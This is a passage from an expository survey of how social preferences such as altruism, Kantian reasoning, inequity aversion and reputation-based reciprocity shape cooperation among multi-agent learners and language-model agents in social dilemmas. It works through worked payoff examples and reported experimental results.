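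Another remedy is for agents to share only part of their reward. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, trained groups of seven agents in Cleanup and in Commons Harvest, which has separate apple patches like HarvestPatch. Each agent kept a share of its reward and divided the rest equally among the other six, so keeping 1/7 amounted to a team reward. After the agents had learned to play selfishly, the experimenters gradually lowered the share each agent kept to see when the group would stop playing that way.

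In Commons Harvest, the group's total rose from 295 when agents kept 33 per cent of their own reward to 540 when they kept 29 per cent. In Cleanup, it peaked at 4,613 when they kept 25 per cent. Keeping 29 or 25 per cent is equivalent to putting a weight of about 0.4 or 0.5 on each other agent's reward. When the experimenters retrained agents without the gradual steps, these shares did better than a team reward in both games. Willis and colleagues suggest that an agent learns more easily when its own actions have a larger effect on its reward. But they ran only five training runs per setting, so the advantage over a team reward may be partly chance.

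Agents still coordinated poorly even when they had every reason to cooperate. In Commons Harvest, seven agents together never collected as much as one agent playing alone. With a team reward, all seven would have gained if one had harvested as it did when alone and the other six had stayed in an empty corner.

In Cleanup, sharing rewards led one agent to clean the river full time and pick no apples. It still did well because it received part of the reward for every apple the others picked. If the agents had cared about each other's rewards to an equivalent degree but transferred none, the cleaner would have ended with no reward of its own.

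In a third game, adding concern for others by sharing rewards slightly lowered the group's total. Agents could eat mushrooms that rewarded only the eater or mushrooms that rewarded everyone, and each kind spread when eaten. The game was not a social dilemma, because the mushrooms that rewarded everyone were also the better long-run choice for a selfish agent. Sharing probably only made good play harder to learn.

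### When altruism makes things worse

Suppose each of two agents can give the other a gift that lowers the giver's payoff by 3 and raises the recipient's by 1. If each counts only the other's payoff, both give and both end at −2. If neither gave, both would get 0. An agent makes such a gift only if it weights the other's payoff more than three times as heavily as its own. Peysakhovich and Lerer therefore recommend an *m* of at most 1/2, so that an agent gives up payoff only when others gain at least as much as it loses.

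That rule prevents wasteful gifts, but altruists who follow it can still do worse than selfish agents. Suppose ten agents share a server that costs 18 a day, so each pays 1.8. A second server would serve all ten equally well for 1 a day. An agent that moves alone pays the whole 1 and saves 0.8, but the other nine must then split the full 18, which costs them 1.8 more in total. A selfish agent moves anyway. The others then have even more reason to follow, and soon all ten pay 0.1 each. An agent with a weight of 1/2 counts the others' extra 1.8 as a loss of 0.9, which is more than it would save, so it stays. The other nine stay for the same reason, and the group keeps paying 18 a day instead of 1.

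*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) analyses several kinds of game, including cost-sharing games like this one. It uses the price of anarchy, which compares the worst equilibrium with the best possible outcome. A value of 2 means that the worst equilibrium can cost twice as much as necessary, or yield half as much as possible. The table gives the upper bounds when all agents have the same weight *a*.

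| Game | *a* = 0 | *a* = 1/2 | *a* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing fixed costs, ten agents | 10 | 20 | No limit |
| Congestion, where delays rise in proportion to use | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3 |
| Building facilities with overlapping benefits | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Congestion, where each agent picks one resource from the same set | 1.33 | 1.14 | 1 |

Altruism raises the bound in the first two rows, leaves it unchanged in the third and lowers it in the fourth. The congestion figures in the second and fourth rows come from earlier work that Chen and colleagues extend. The last row covers only equilibria in which agents do not randomise.

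All these figures describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game of each kind, so they do not show that altruism usually does harm. Altruism improves the bound for the best equilibrium, which in the congestion games of the second row falls from 2 for selfish agents to 1 for agents that weight everyone equally. An agent that is reluctant to disturb others will stay in a good arrangement as well as a bad one. For example, the ten altruists would stay on the cheap server if something moved them there together.

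Most real systems would contain both altruists and selfish agents. Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, note that adding altruists to a selfish population can worsen traffic on some road networks. They look for conditions that rule this out in networks built by joining roads only end to end or side by side.

### Choosing for everyone

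An agent that doesn't care about the others can still escape the expensive server by considering what would happen if everyone moved. The economist John Roemer built a theory of cooperation on this idea, naming it after Kant's principle that people should act only on rules they could want everybody to follow. *Kant-Q* (Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari, 2026) applies the theory to learning agents. In a game where all agents have the same options and payoffs, a simple Kantian equilibrium is the action that each agent would prefer everyone to take.

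A Kantian agent compares only the outcomes in which all agents do the same thing, and chooses the action that is best for itself among them. In the server example, each agent pays 1.8 if all stay and 0.1 if all move, so it moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, so it cooperates. In the gift example, each gets −2 if both give and 0 if neither does, so it keeps its gift. A Kantian agent still maximises its own payoff and does not need to know what the others receive.

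The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull proposed a partial version, which they derived from a model of how preferences evolve. Their *homo moralis* has the utility

(1 − *k*) × actual payoff + *k* × payoff if the other did the same

In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, cooperating with a cooperator yields 3 whatever the value of *k*. Defecting yields 5(1 − *k*) + *k*, or 5 − 4*k*, so the agent cooperates once *k* reaches 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating yields 3*k* and defecting yields 1, so the agent cooperates once *k* reaches 1/3. When *k* is at least 1/2, the agent therefore cooperates whatever the other does. The table compares these thresholds with the altruist's.

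| Game | Expected move of the other | Altruist's weight *a* | *Homo moralis* weight *k* |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | Cooperate | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 | Defect | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0 | Cooperate | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| T = 4, R = 3, P = 2, S = 0 | Defect | 1 | 2/3 |

The threshold against a cooperator is (T − R)/(T − P), which is also the minimum probability of another round that selfish agents need to sustain cooperation by grim trigger. In a repeated game, a defector expects its partner to defect too from the next round on. *Homo moralis* gives weight to the payoff it would get if its partner also defected, even in a single round where the partner may cooperate.

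Two copies of one program that face the same situation and do not randomise will make the same choice. Suppose an agent meets an exact copy of itself with probability *k*, and otherwise a partner that chooses independently. If it assumes that the copy will do whatever it does, its expected payoff is the *homo moralis* utility, and even a selfish agent will cooperate when *k* is high enough. Decision theorists disagree about that assumption. Under causal decision theory, the agent cannot affect the copy's choice, so it takes that choice as given and defects. Under functional decision theory, the agent treats both choices as results of the same reasoning, so it cooperates with a copy. Bharadwaj and colleagues note that ordinary learners behave more like causal decision theorists, because they treat other agents as a fixed part of the environment.

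### Kantian learners and language models

*Game-theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2020) introduced Kantian equilibrium to researchers on artificial agents, but concluded that implementable behaviour would need less general concepts. Kant-Q, a variant of Q-learning, narrows the problem to games with identical roles. In Q-learning, an agent keeps a table of the long-run reward it expects from each action in each state. A Kant-Q agent's table instead holds the reward it expects if everyone takes that action. After each step, the agent finds out whether all the others took the same action as it did, and updates the table only if they did.

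Bharadwaj and colleagues prove that all the agents' tables converge to the same values, and that an agent which picks the best action in its table follows a Kantian equilibrium. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the Kant-Q agents and the agents with a team reward learned to always cooperate, while ordinary selfish learners always defected.

A harder test used a simulated fishery from GovSim, a benchmark originally made for language models. With five agents, the lake holds up to 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, the lake recovers fully and each catches 120 tons in a year. With 200 agents, the lake is proportionally larger. An equality score of 1 means equal catches.

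| Learners | Tons per agent, group of 5 | Equality, group of 5 | Tons per agent, group of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kant-Q, shared exploration | 120 | 1.00 | 120 |
| Kant-Q, separate exploration | 50 | 0.95 | 20 |
| Team reward | 113 | 0.70 | 20 |
| Selfish | 20 | 0.90 | 20 |

The team-reward agents in the table explored at random 10 per cent of the time. When they explored 50 per cent of the time, they caught only 2 tons each in the group of five and 48 tons each in the group of 200. The small group learned roughly how much to take in total, but a team reward does not depend on who gets the fish, and some agents took much more than others.

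Kant-Q's perfect scores required shared exploration. The agents agreed on a random seed in advance, so they all tried the same action at the same time during training. In effect, the group learned as one agent. When they explored separately, their actions seldom matched, so they rarely updated their tables. The team-reward agents always explored separately, so the experiment does not show how well they would have done with a shared seed. Agents from one developer could easily share a seed, but agents from competing developers might not. Kant-Q also cannot recognise or punish a partner that always defects.

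Language models can apply the Kantian rule without such training, since a prompt can state it. In *Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, language-model agents draw on limited shared computing resources. Some are prompted to maximise their own payoff and others to reason in a Kantian way. The paper concludes that models can, with several qualifications, reproduce Kantian reasoning, and that it may be useful in practice. The results depended on how the prompt described a Kantian agent, and weaker models sometimes seemed more effective. This makes it hard to tell how much of the effect came from the Kantian principle rather than the wording.

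### When roles differ

The Kantian rule works badly when agents should do different things. In the Escape Room, one agent must pull the lever to let the other out. Nobody leaves if both pull the lever or both go to the door, so no single action is good for everyone to take. A rule such as "whoever is nearer the lever pulls it" would solve the problem, but the agents would then have to compare whole policies instead of actions. Bharadwaj and colleagues leave that extension to future work.

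When agents also differ in their abilities or resources, it is unclear what it would mean for everyone to do the same. Roemer proposes that each agent consider everyone changing their action by the same proportion, or by the same amount. The result then depends on how one describes the action. Suppose two agents each have a 10-hour day, and one fishes for 8 hours and the other for 2. If both cut their fishing by a fifth, they fish for 6.4 and 1.6 hours. If both increase their rest by a fifth, they fish for 7.6 and 0.4 hours. The total is 8 hours either way, but the first agent will prefer the rule about rest, and the second will prefer the rule about fishing.

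*Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (2026) identifies this kind of disagreement as an obstacle to Kantian cooperation, even among agents that can commit to it. Inequality is another obstacle because, beyond a certain level, it leaves some agents worse off under the proportional rule than they would be if everyone were selfish. Those agents have no reason to join unless someone redistributes resources first. *A Model for Partial Kantian Cooperation* (2016) adds that the outcome depends on the status quo. An agent that already takes more than the others would keep its advantage if everyone cut back by the same proportion.

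Team reasoning, which Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden developed, handles different roles more directly. A team reasoner asks "What should we do?", finds the best combination of actions for the group and does its own part. In the Escape Room, the best combination is for one agent to pull the lever and the other to leave.

Team reasoning also solves a problem that altruism cannot. Suppose two agents each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low and nothing if their choices differ. An agent that expects its partner to choose Low does best by choosing Low, however much it cares about its partner, because their payoffs are always the same. A team reasoner chooses High because the pair does best when both choose High.

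A team-reasoning agent still needs grounds to believe that its partner is reasoning the same way. In Bacharach's account, people start to think as a team when features of the situation lead them to see it as a problem for "us". Sugden puts more weight on each member's assurance that the others will do their part. Even two committed team reasoners may get stuck when several combinations of actions are equally good. In the Escape Room, either agent could pull the lever, so they need another way to decide which one will.

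## Penalising inequality between agents

In the Escape Room, under the best plan for the pair, one agent gains 10 points and the other loses 1 by pulling the lever. A team reward depends only on the total of 9, not on how the points are divided. If the two agents work for different people, the person whose agent pulled the lever may well object. On the equity view, an agent should lose utility both when it has less than others (envy) and when it has more (guilt). Guilt discourages an agent from taking advantage of others, and envy gives it a reason to resist agents that take advantage of it.

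### Envy and guilt as two numbers

The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed the formula on which later work with learning agents builds. If agent *i* gets the payoff x*ᵢ* in a group of N, its utility is

x*ᵢ* − α/(N − 1) · Σ*ⱼ* max(x*ⱼ* − x*ᵢ*, 0) − β/(N − 1) · Σ*ⱼ* max(x*ᵢ* − x*ⱼ*, 0)

The parameter α sets the strength of envy and β the strength of guilt. The agent compares itself with each of the others but ignores inequality among the others. Dividing by N − 1 keeps the penalty from growing with group size.

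With only two agents, the formula becomes a weighted sum whose weights depend on who is ahead:

- Ahead: (1 − β) × own payoff + β × other's payoff
- Behind: (1 + α) × own payoff − α × other's payoff

An agent that is ahead therefore acts like an altruist with a weight *a* of β/(1 − β), while an agent that is behind acts like a competitor. At β = 1/2, an agent that is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the other agent. At β = 1, it would throw a dollar away to reduce its lead. Fehr and Schmidt thought this implausible in people and required β to be below 1. They set no upper limit on α, the weight on envy, so someone with α = 4 would pay a dollar to reduce the payoff of a person who is ahead by 1.25 dollars. They also assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, although a designer can choose any values.

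In a rival formula by Gary Bolton and Axel Ockenfels, each agent compares its payoff only with the group's average. This needs less information, because an agent can work out the average from the group's total. But the average does not show who is ahead. Suppose four cooperators get 3 each and a defector gets 8. A cooperator could bring the average down from 4 to 3, matching its own payoff, by taking 5 from either the defector or another cooperator, and the formula gives it no reason to prefer taking from the defector. Fehr and Schmidt object that people in experiments mostly punish defectors.

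### The experimental basis

Much of the evidence for the formula comes from the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. A selfish responder would accept any positive amount. But in the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt collected, 71 per cent of offers were between 40 and 50 per cent of the sum, fewer than 4 per cent were below 20 per cent, and responders often rejected low offers.

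Envy can explain the rejections. Accepting a share *s* below one half gives a utility of *s* − α(1 − 2*s*), while rejecting it gives 0. The responder therefore rejects any share below α/(1 + 2α). Fehr and Schmidt chose a distribution of envy to match the experiments:

| Envy α | Share of people | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | Any |
| 0.5 | 30% | 1/4 |
| 1 | 30% | 1/3 |
| 4 | 10% | 4/9 |

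From the offers, they inferred that 30 per cent of people have no guilt, 30 per cent have a β of 0.25 and 40 per cent have a β of 0.6.

They fitted these numbers to ultimatum games, so the numbers need to be tested on other games. In a public goods game where four people each get back half of everything the group contributes, only people with a β above 0.5 would consider contributing, and a single free-rider is enough to make the others stop. By the numbers above, fewer than 3 per cent of groups would consist entirely of people with a β that high. In the final rounds of 12 such experiments, with various group sizes and returns, 73 per cent of people contributed nothing.

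When players can pay to fine each other, envy helps cooperation, because cooperators who have earned less than defectors want to reduce the defectors' earnings. Fehr and Schmidt's figures imply that about 61 per cent of groups of four can then sustain full cooperation. In the experiment they used for comparison, about 80 per cent of people contributed everything. They regard the comparison as only a rough test.

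The formula does worse in the dictator game, where one player decides the split. It predicts that people will give half or nothing, depending on whether β is above 1/2, but in one experiment 60 per cent gave something in between. Letting guilt rise more steeply as the lead widens would solve this problem. There is also evidence that people sometimes prefer a larger total to a more equal split. Researchers still often use the two parameters to describe choices, including those of language models.

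If several proposers compete and the responder takes the best offer, the formula predicts that the responder gets everything, however much the proposers dislike inequality. A proposer cannot prevent an unequal result by making a lower offer, because another will outbid it. Experiments in four countries, with nine proposers competing, reached this outcome after about five or six rounds.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma with envy and guilt

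In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, inequity aversion leaves the equal outcomes unchanged and lowers both players' utility in the unequal ones:

| Own move | Other's move | Own payoff | Other's payoff | Utility | Utility at α = 1, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | 5 | −5α | −5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 0 | 5 − 5β | 2 |
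| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating yields 3 and defecting yields 5 − 5β, so an agent needs a β of at least 0.4 to cooperate. While the agent is ahead, this amount of guilt is equivalent to an altruistic weight of 2/3, which is also the minimum weight an altruist needs to cooperate with a cooperator.

Against a defector, an altruist with a weight of 1/4 or more cooperates because its partner gains so much, but an inequity-averse agent defects. The inequity-averse agent gets −5α by cooperating, which is never above 0, and 1 by defecting. Guilt has no effect because the agent is not ahead in either case, and envy makes cooperating worse. When both agents have a β above 0.4, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both equilibria, as in a Stag Hunt. Moderate altruism turns the same game into Chicken.

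An inequity-averse agent that expects its partner to defect will not let itself be exploited, but it may also fail to cooperate with a partner like itself. With guilt of β = 0.6 and no envy, it cooperates if it thinks its partner is at least 50 per cent likely to cooperate. That threshold rises to 86 per cent with envy of α = 1, and to 95 per cent with α = 4. If agents cannot punish each other, a designer who wants cooperation should therefore give them guilt without envy.

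Cooperation is easier if one player moves first. In Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, 40 per cent of people feel enough guilt to cooperate if their partner does, so only 16 per cent of random pairs could sustain cooperation when both players move at once. If a selfish player moves first and the other sees the move, cooperating gives the first player a 40 per cent chance of getting 3, worth 1.2 on average, while defecting gives it 1. It therefore does best to cooperate. Fehr and Schmidt cite two experiments in which first movers cooperated much more often than players who moved simultaneously.

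### Inequity-averse learners

In 2018, Hughes and colleagues adapted the formula to Markov games. They could not simply compare rewards at each time step, because agents eat apples at different moments. An agent would feel guilty whenever it ate an apple and envious whenever another agent did, even if all of them ate equally often. They therefore gave each agent *j* a smoothed reward, a running total that fades with time:

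e*ⱼ*(t) = γλ · e*ⱼ*(t − 1) + r*ⱼ*(t)

Here r*ⱼ*(t) is agent j's reward at time step t, γ is the discount factor and λ controls how fast old rewards fade. At every step, an agent loses α/(N − 1) for each point by which another agent's smoothed reward exceeds its own, and β/(N − 1) for each point by which its own exceeds another's. Each agent can see everyone's smoothed reward.

A search over parameter values gave the strongest results with α = 5 and β = 0.05. This β can be much smaller than the 0.4 required in the Prisoner's Dilemma because the agent incurs the penalty again at each step until its lead fades. Suppose γλ is 0.95 and all five agents are level when one eats an apple. Its lead counts as 1, then 0.95, then 0.9025 and so on, for a total of 20 if nobody else eats. Ignoring discounting, the penalty totals 0.05 × 20 = 1, which cancels the value of the apple. An agent with α = 5 that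 sees one of the four others eat an apple loses 5/4 × 20 = 25.

The learners were actor-critic agents. In this design, one part of the agent, the actor, chooses actions, while another, the critic, estimates future reward to help judge whether those actions were good. Hughes and colleagues tested guilt and envy separately in groups of five:

| Game | Guilt | Envy |
|---|---|---|
| Cleanup | Large total reward when all five had it | No improvement |
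| Harvest | Small improvement when all five had it | More apples eaten and better sustainability, even with one envious agent, but heavy fines |

In Cleanup, two of the five guilty agents consistently cleaned a lot. A guilty agent that was ahead could reduce its penalty by clearing waste, because this made more apples grow for the others. Punishment was less useful, since fining an agent for staying in the field does not make cleaning more attractive.

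In Harvest, a single envious agent fined agents that took too many apples, and they learned to leave more unpicked. But each fine took 50 apples' worth of reward from its target, so the group lost much of what it gained from the extra apples. Guilt gave a noisier signal in Harvest because the effect of taking an apple depended on a rapidly changing arrangement of other apples.

The same preferences also led agents to give up reward or destroy it. In a small two-player game where one agent started with all the apples, guilty agents sometimes pressed a button that sent their remaining apples to the other agent. In another game, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer partner's remaining apples, although they gained nothing by it. Selfish learners pressed neither button.

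### A penalty as an early warning

Hughes and colleagues argue that inequity aversion helps agents learn which actions cause harm later, and call it an "early warning system". In Harvest, an agent that strips a patch of apples has trouble connecting this with the shortage that follows much later. Guilt penalises the agent as soon as it has more than the others, and envy prompts them to punish it at about the same time.

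In a test of this idea, delaying the guilt signal in Cleanup and the envy signal in Harvest removed the benefits. This is good evidence that timing matters, because the agents still received the signals. Inequity aversion may therefore work here mainly as a training aid. An agent that could predict the long-term effects of its actions might not need the signals, though it might still choose to free-ride.

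The paper's appendix shows that the warning from guilt has to be strong. In its simplified short-run model, an agent that cooperates gives up reward without yet helping anyone. Cooperating then beats defecting only when the fraction of cooperators is larger than 1/β, so β must be above 1. Fehr and Schmidt ruled out such strong guilt in people. A learner can reach that strength with a much smaller β because the penalty accumulates over many steps.

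Hughes and colleagues admit that their guilty agents are "quite exploitable", since cooperation in Cleanup required the whole group to be guilty. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a guilty agent defects against a known defector, but in a larger group it can be behind some agents and ahead of others. If it eats a few apples while another agent cleans, it is penalised for having more than the cleaner, even when three free-riders have far more than either of them.

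### Later tests

The original method has been less reliable in more recent experiments. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) tests a utility that combines altruism and fairness, and also reports results for pairs of inequity-averse agents in Cleanup. These pairs shared rewards fairly evenly, but their performance fluctuated widely.

Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, tested the original design with a different learning algorithm. In Cleanup, strong guilt made the agents stop eating, so the best version found used only weak guilt and produced modest results. In Commons Harvest, with seven agents, the group's total averaged −1,935 because the agents almost stopped harvesting or fired at one another. The maps, group sizes and parameters also differed, so these are not exact replications. But they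 suggest that the 2018 result, in which a single agent successfully policed the others, does not generalise to a whole group of inequity-averse agents.

Mohamed and colleagues think the smoothed rewards are part of the problem. An agent that has just cleaned the river has a low smoothed reward even though apples are about to grow for it, while one that has just eaten has a high smoothed reward, so strong guilt teaches it to stop eating. They therefore had each agent use its own critic to estimate every agent's future reward from that agent's position, and added these estimates to the comparison.

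They also removed the need to see others' rewards, which are rarely visible outside a simulation. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from its observations and actions, then applies this model to the others' observations and actions to estimate what it would have earned in their place. These estimates replace the true rewards in the inequity-aversion formula.

With both changes, five agents in Cleanup shared the apples and the cleaning almost equally. They produced more than the agents with the original design, and their poorest agent earned more than twice as much as the poorest agent with that design. Their total was about 12 per cent below that of the highest-producing group, whose agents valued the others' average reward, but the poorest agent in that group earned nothing.

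The comparison also changed how agents judged the future, so it is unclear how much of this improvement came from estimating rewards. The method still gives agents access to the others' observations and actions during training, and it worked less well when agents could see only part of the map. In that case, an agent applied its critic to views of different parts of the map and reacted to inequalities that did not exist. Cooperation among inequity-averse agents collapsed, and removing the estimate of future reward only partly restored it.

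### Agents with unequal prospects

The formula penalises any gap in payoffs, but agents' payoffs can differ for reasons unrelated to how they behave. Fehr and Schmidt predicted that cooperation would be harder to sustain when some players benefit more than others. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, illustrate the problem with two prisoners, one of whom gets five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. If this prisoner defects on the other, he serves five years and his victim serves three. Under the formula, the victim should feel guilty for serving less time, and the defector should feel envious.

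One test used a version of Harvest with ten agents, where five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. The low earners fell behind however they played, and under the resulting envy penalties they learned to stop moving. The high earners then collected the remaining apples.

To correct this, Demir and colleagues rescale each agent's smoothed reward to its own past range, so that 0 is the lowest level the agent has reached so far and 1 is the highest. They also allow stronger social preferences for agents with more influence, and let agents learn about distant agents through those they can see. With these changes, both types of agent stayed active in Harvest and attacked each other less. In a two-player coin-collecting game, both learned to leave the other's coins alone.

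However, comparing an agent only with its own past can hide unfairness. An agent that others have always kept poor may never reach a high reward, so a small gain can put it at the top of its range and make it look well off. The designer still has to decide which differences count as natural and which as unfair.

### Choosing the strength of envy and guilt

Hughes and colleagues set the strength of envy and guilt by trying many values. *Evolving intrinsic motivations for altruistic behavior* (2018) instead sets the agents' social preferences by evolution. Each agent has a small network that turns information about the players' rewards into an intrinsic reward. The network's weights play roughly the role of envy and guilt. Networks whose agents get more reward over an episode are more likely to survive, while the agents still learn how to act through reinforcement learning.

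In *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (2024), agents trade resources and vote under different systems of government. The study calculates their envy and guilt from the simulation rather than assuming them in advance. Zhang, FeldmanHall and colleagues (2024) report in *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through vicarious learning* that people can acquire both kinds of aversion by learning what others prefer.

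## Making concern for others depend on conduct: reciprocity and reputation

An inequity-averse agent loses the same utility when it falls behind a partner, whether the partner got ahead by luck or by cheating. On the conditional view, an agent should instead care about others that behave well and care less, or not at all, about those that do not. Such an agent cooperates with a good partner even where no contract applies, as an altruist would, but defectors can exploit it less than they could an altruist. If many agents act this way, even a selfish agent has a reason to behave well, because others will treat it better.

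Designers can write reciprocity into the agent's utility, so that the weight it gives a partner depends on the partner's kindness or character. They can instead show the agent each partner's reputation, a record of past conduct, and let it choose how to respond. Or they can reward the agent for its own good standing.

### Kindness, character and standing

The economist Matthew Rabin, in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics* (1993), made utility depend on kindness. To measure an agent's kindness, one takes what it gives its partner, subtracts the midpoint between the most and the least it could reasonably have given, and divides by the difference between the two. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, an agent facing a cooperator can give it 3 or 0. The midpoint is 1.5, so cooperating has a kindness of 1/2 and defecting a kindness of −1/2. The values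 are the same against a defector. The agent's utility is then

own payoff + *w* × partner's kindness × (1 + own kindness)

Rabin's formula has *w* = 1, but a designer could choose any strength.

| Own move | Other's move | Own payoff | Utility | Utility at *w* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | Cooperate | 3 | 3 + 0.75*w* | 7.5 |
| Cooperate | Defect | 0 | −0.75*w* | −4.5 |
| Defect | Cooperate | 5 | 5 + 0.25*w* | 6.5 |
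| Defect | Defect | 1 | 1 − 0.25*w* | −0.5 |

The agent cooperates with a cooperator when *w* is at least 4, and it never cooperates with a defector. As with guilt, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are then both equilibria. Unlike guilt, kindness depends on what the partner could have done, so a partner with no choice has a kindness of zero, whatever payoff the agent receives. Because kindness is a fraction, it does not grow with the payoffs, so an agent with a fixed *w* acts more selfishly as the stakes rise.

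David Levine, in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (1998), made the weight depend on the partner's character instead. Each agent has an altruism *a* between −1 (spiteful) and 1, and agent *i* gives agent *j*'s payoff a weight of

(a*ᵢ* + λa*ⱼ*)/(1 + λ)

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the partner's altruism matters. This gives less protection than it seems to. Take an agent with an altruism of 0.8 and λ = 1. Its weight on a partner like itself is 0.8, enough to cooperate with a cooperator in the game above. Its weight on a selfish partner is still 0.4, and cooperating with a defector takes only 1/4. The agent therefore keeps cooperating while the selfish partner defects, and would stop only if the partner's altruism were below −0.3. It also has to infer that altruism from behaviour.

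An agent that receives a bonus for good standing cooperates whenever the bonus exceeds the reward it gives up by cooperating, even in a round it knows is the last. But the bonus depends on the agent's recorded reputation, so false praise can earn it as well as good conduct can. *SkyChain Intelligence* (2026), a design for agents that hand computing tasks to one another, avoids this by including the partner's reputation in an agent's reward instead of the agent's own. Agents should then learn to avoid partners with a low reputation, which would receive fewer tasks.

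### Helping those who help others

Most research on reputation keeps agents' utilities selfish and examines when they would cooperate because others can see their record. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can repay the other directly. Under indirect reciprocity, agents help those that have helped others, so third parties repay an agent's help.

The usual test is the donor game, in which each encounter lets one agent give up a payoff *c* to give another a larger benefit *b*. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed in 1998 how a simple record, the image score, can support cooperation. An agent's score rises when it helps and falls when it refuses, and donors help only recipients whose score is high enough.

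Suppose *b* = 5 and *c* = 1, each agent is a donor once and a recipient once per round, and donors also help anyone whose score they do not know. A helpful agent gives 1 and receives 5, so it nets 4. An agent that never helps gives nothing, but donors that know its score refuse to help it. If donors know the score with probability *q*, this agent nets 5(1 − *q*) on average. It gets 4.5 at *q* = 0.1, which is more than the helpful agent, but only 2.5 at *q* = 0.5. The two do equally well at *q* = 1/5, and in general the helpful agent does better when *q* exceeds *c*/*b*.

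If both agents can help each other at once, the donor game is a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = *b*, R = *b* − *c*, P = 0 and S = −*c*. As in the earlier models, *c*/*b* is then the minimum weight an altruist must put on the other agent's payoff to cooperate, the minimum chance of another round for grim trigger to sustain cooperation, and the minimum weight *k* for *homo moralis* to cooperate. With these payoffs, a 20 per cent chance that the next partner knows an agent's record gives the agent as much reason to help as caring about others a fifth as much as about itself.

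A flaw in image scoring is that a donor lowers its own score by refusing a known free-rider, because the score does not reflect why it refused. At *q* = 0.5, refusing saves the donor 1, but it loses an average of 2.5 if its score falls below the threshold, so it does better to help everyone. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, call agents that do this second-order free-riders, since they leave punishment to others. Once they have taken over the population, nobody refuses free-riders, and refusing to help again gives a higher payoff than helping.

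### Justified refusal

The remedy is to judge a donor by whom it refused as well as by whether it refused. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa examined rules that can base a donor's new reputation, good or bad, on its action and both agents' current reputations. Eight of these norms, the "leading eight", keep cooperation stable. All eight rate an agent good for helping a good recipient and bad for refusing one, and all let a good donor refuse a bad recipient without losing its reputation. There are eight because three other cases can each be rated good or bad: a good donor helping a bad recipient, a bad donor helping a bad recipient, and a bad donor refusing a bad recipient.

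In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2025) compared four simpler norms that ignore the donor's reputation. All four approve of helping a good recipient and disapprove of refusing one. Two of them, stern judging and simple standing, belong to the leading eight. The simulations used populations of 100 agents that imitated successful strategies, with occasional errors and *b* set to five times *c*.

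| Norm | Helping a bad recipient | Refusing a bad recipient | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 0.96 |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 0.75 |
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 0.51 |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 0.24 |

Under shunning, an agent that meets a bad recipient becomes bad whatever it does, so bad reputations spread through the population.

These figures assume that everyone agrees on each agent's reputation. When observers judge privately, a single mistake under stern judging leads to more. Suppose agent A wrongly believes that B is bad and refuses to help it. Everyone who thinks B is good now rates A as bad. C missed the encounter, still thinks well of A and helps it, and so loses its own reputation with those who think A is bad. Hilbe and colleagues found in 2018 that the leading eight can become unstable when observers disagree in this way, according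 to *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026). In the simulations by Pires and colleagues, a norm close to stern judging produced the most cooperation with public reputations and almost none with private ones. A norm close to image scoring produced moderate cooperation in both settings, because an observer that ignores the recipient's reputation cannot be misled by it. A designer who wants to use a strict norm therefore needs a shared record of reputations.

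### Learners with a reputation system

Even with a good norm and a shared record, universal refusal to cooperate remains an equilibrium, because nobody gains by earning a reputation that others ignore. Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) tested whether learners could reach the cooperative equilibrium instead in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*. Ten Q-learners played the two-way version of the game, and a central observer applied stern judging impartially. Evolutionary models predict about 70 per cent cooperation when *b* is five times *c*, but the learners did barely better than under a norm that rated everyone as bad. When *b* was ten times *c*, they reached only about 40 per cent cooperation.

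The learners also had to agree on what the labels meant. They could sustain cooperation by all helping agents marked 1 or all helping agents marked 0, but not with a mixture of the two. When two of the ten agents were fixed to help only those marked 1, the other eight reliably learned to do the same.

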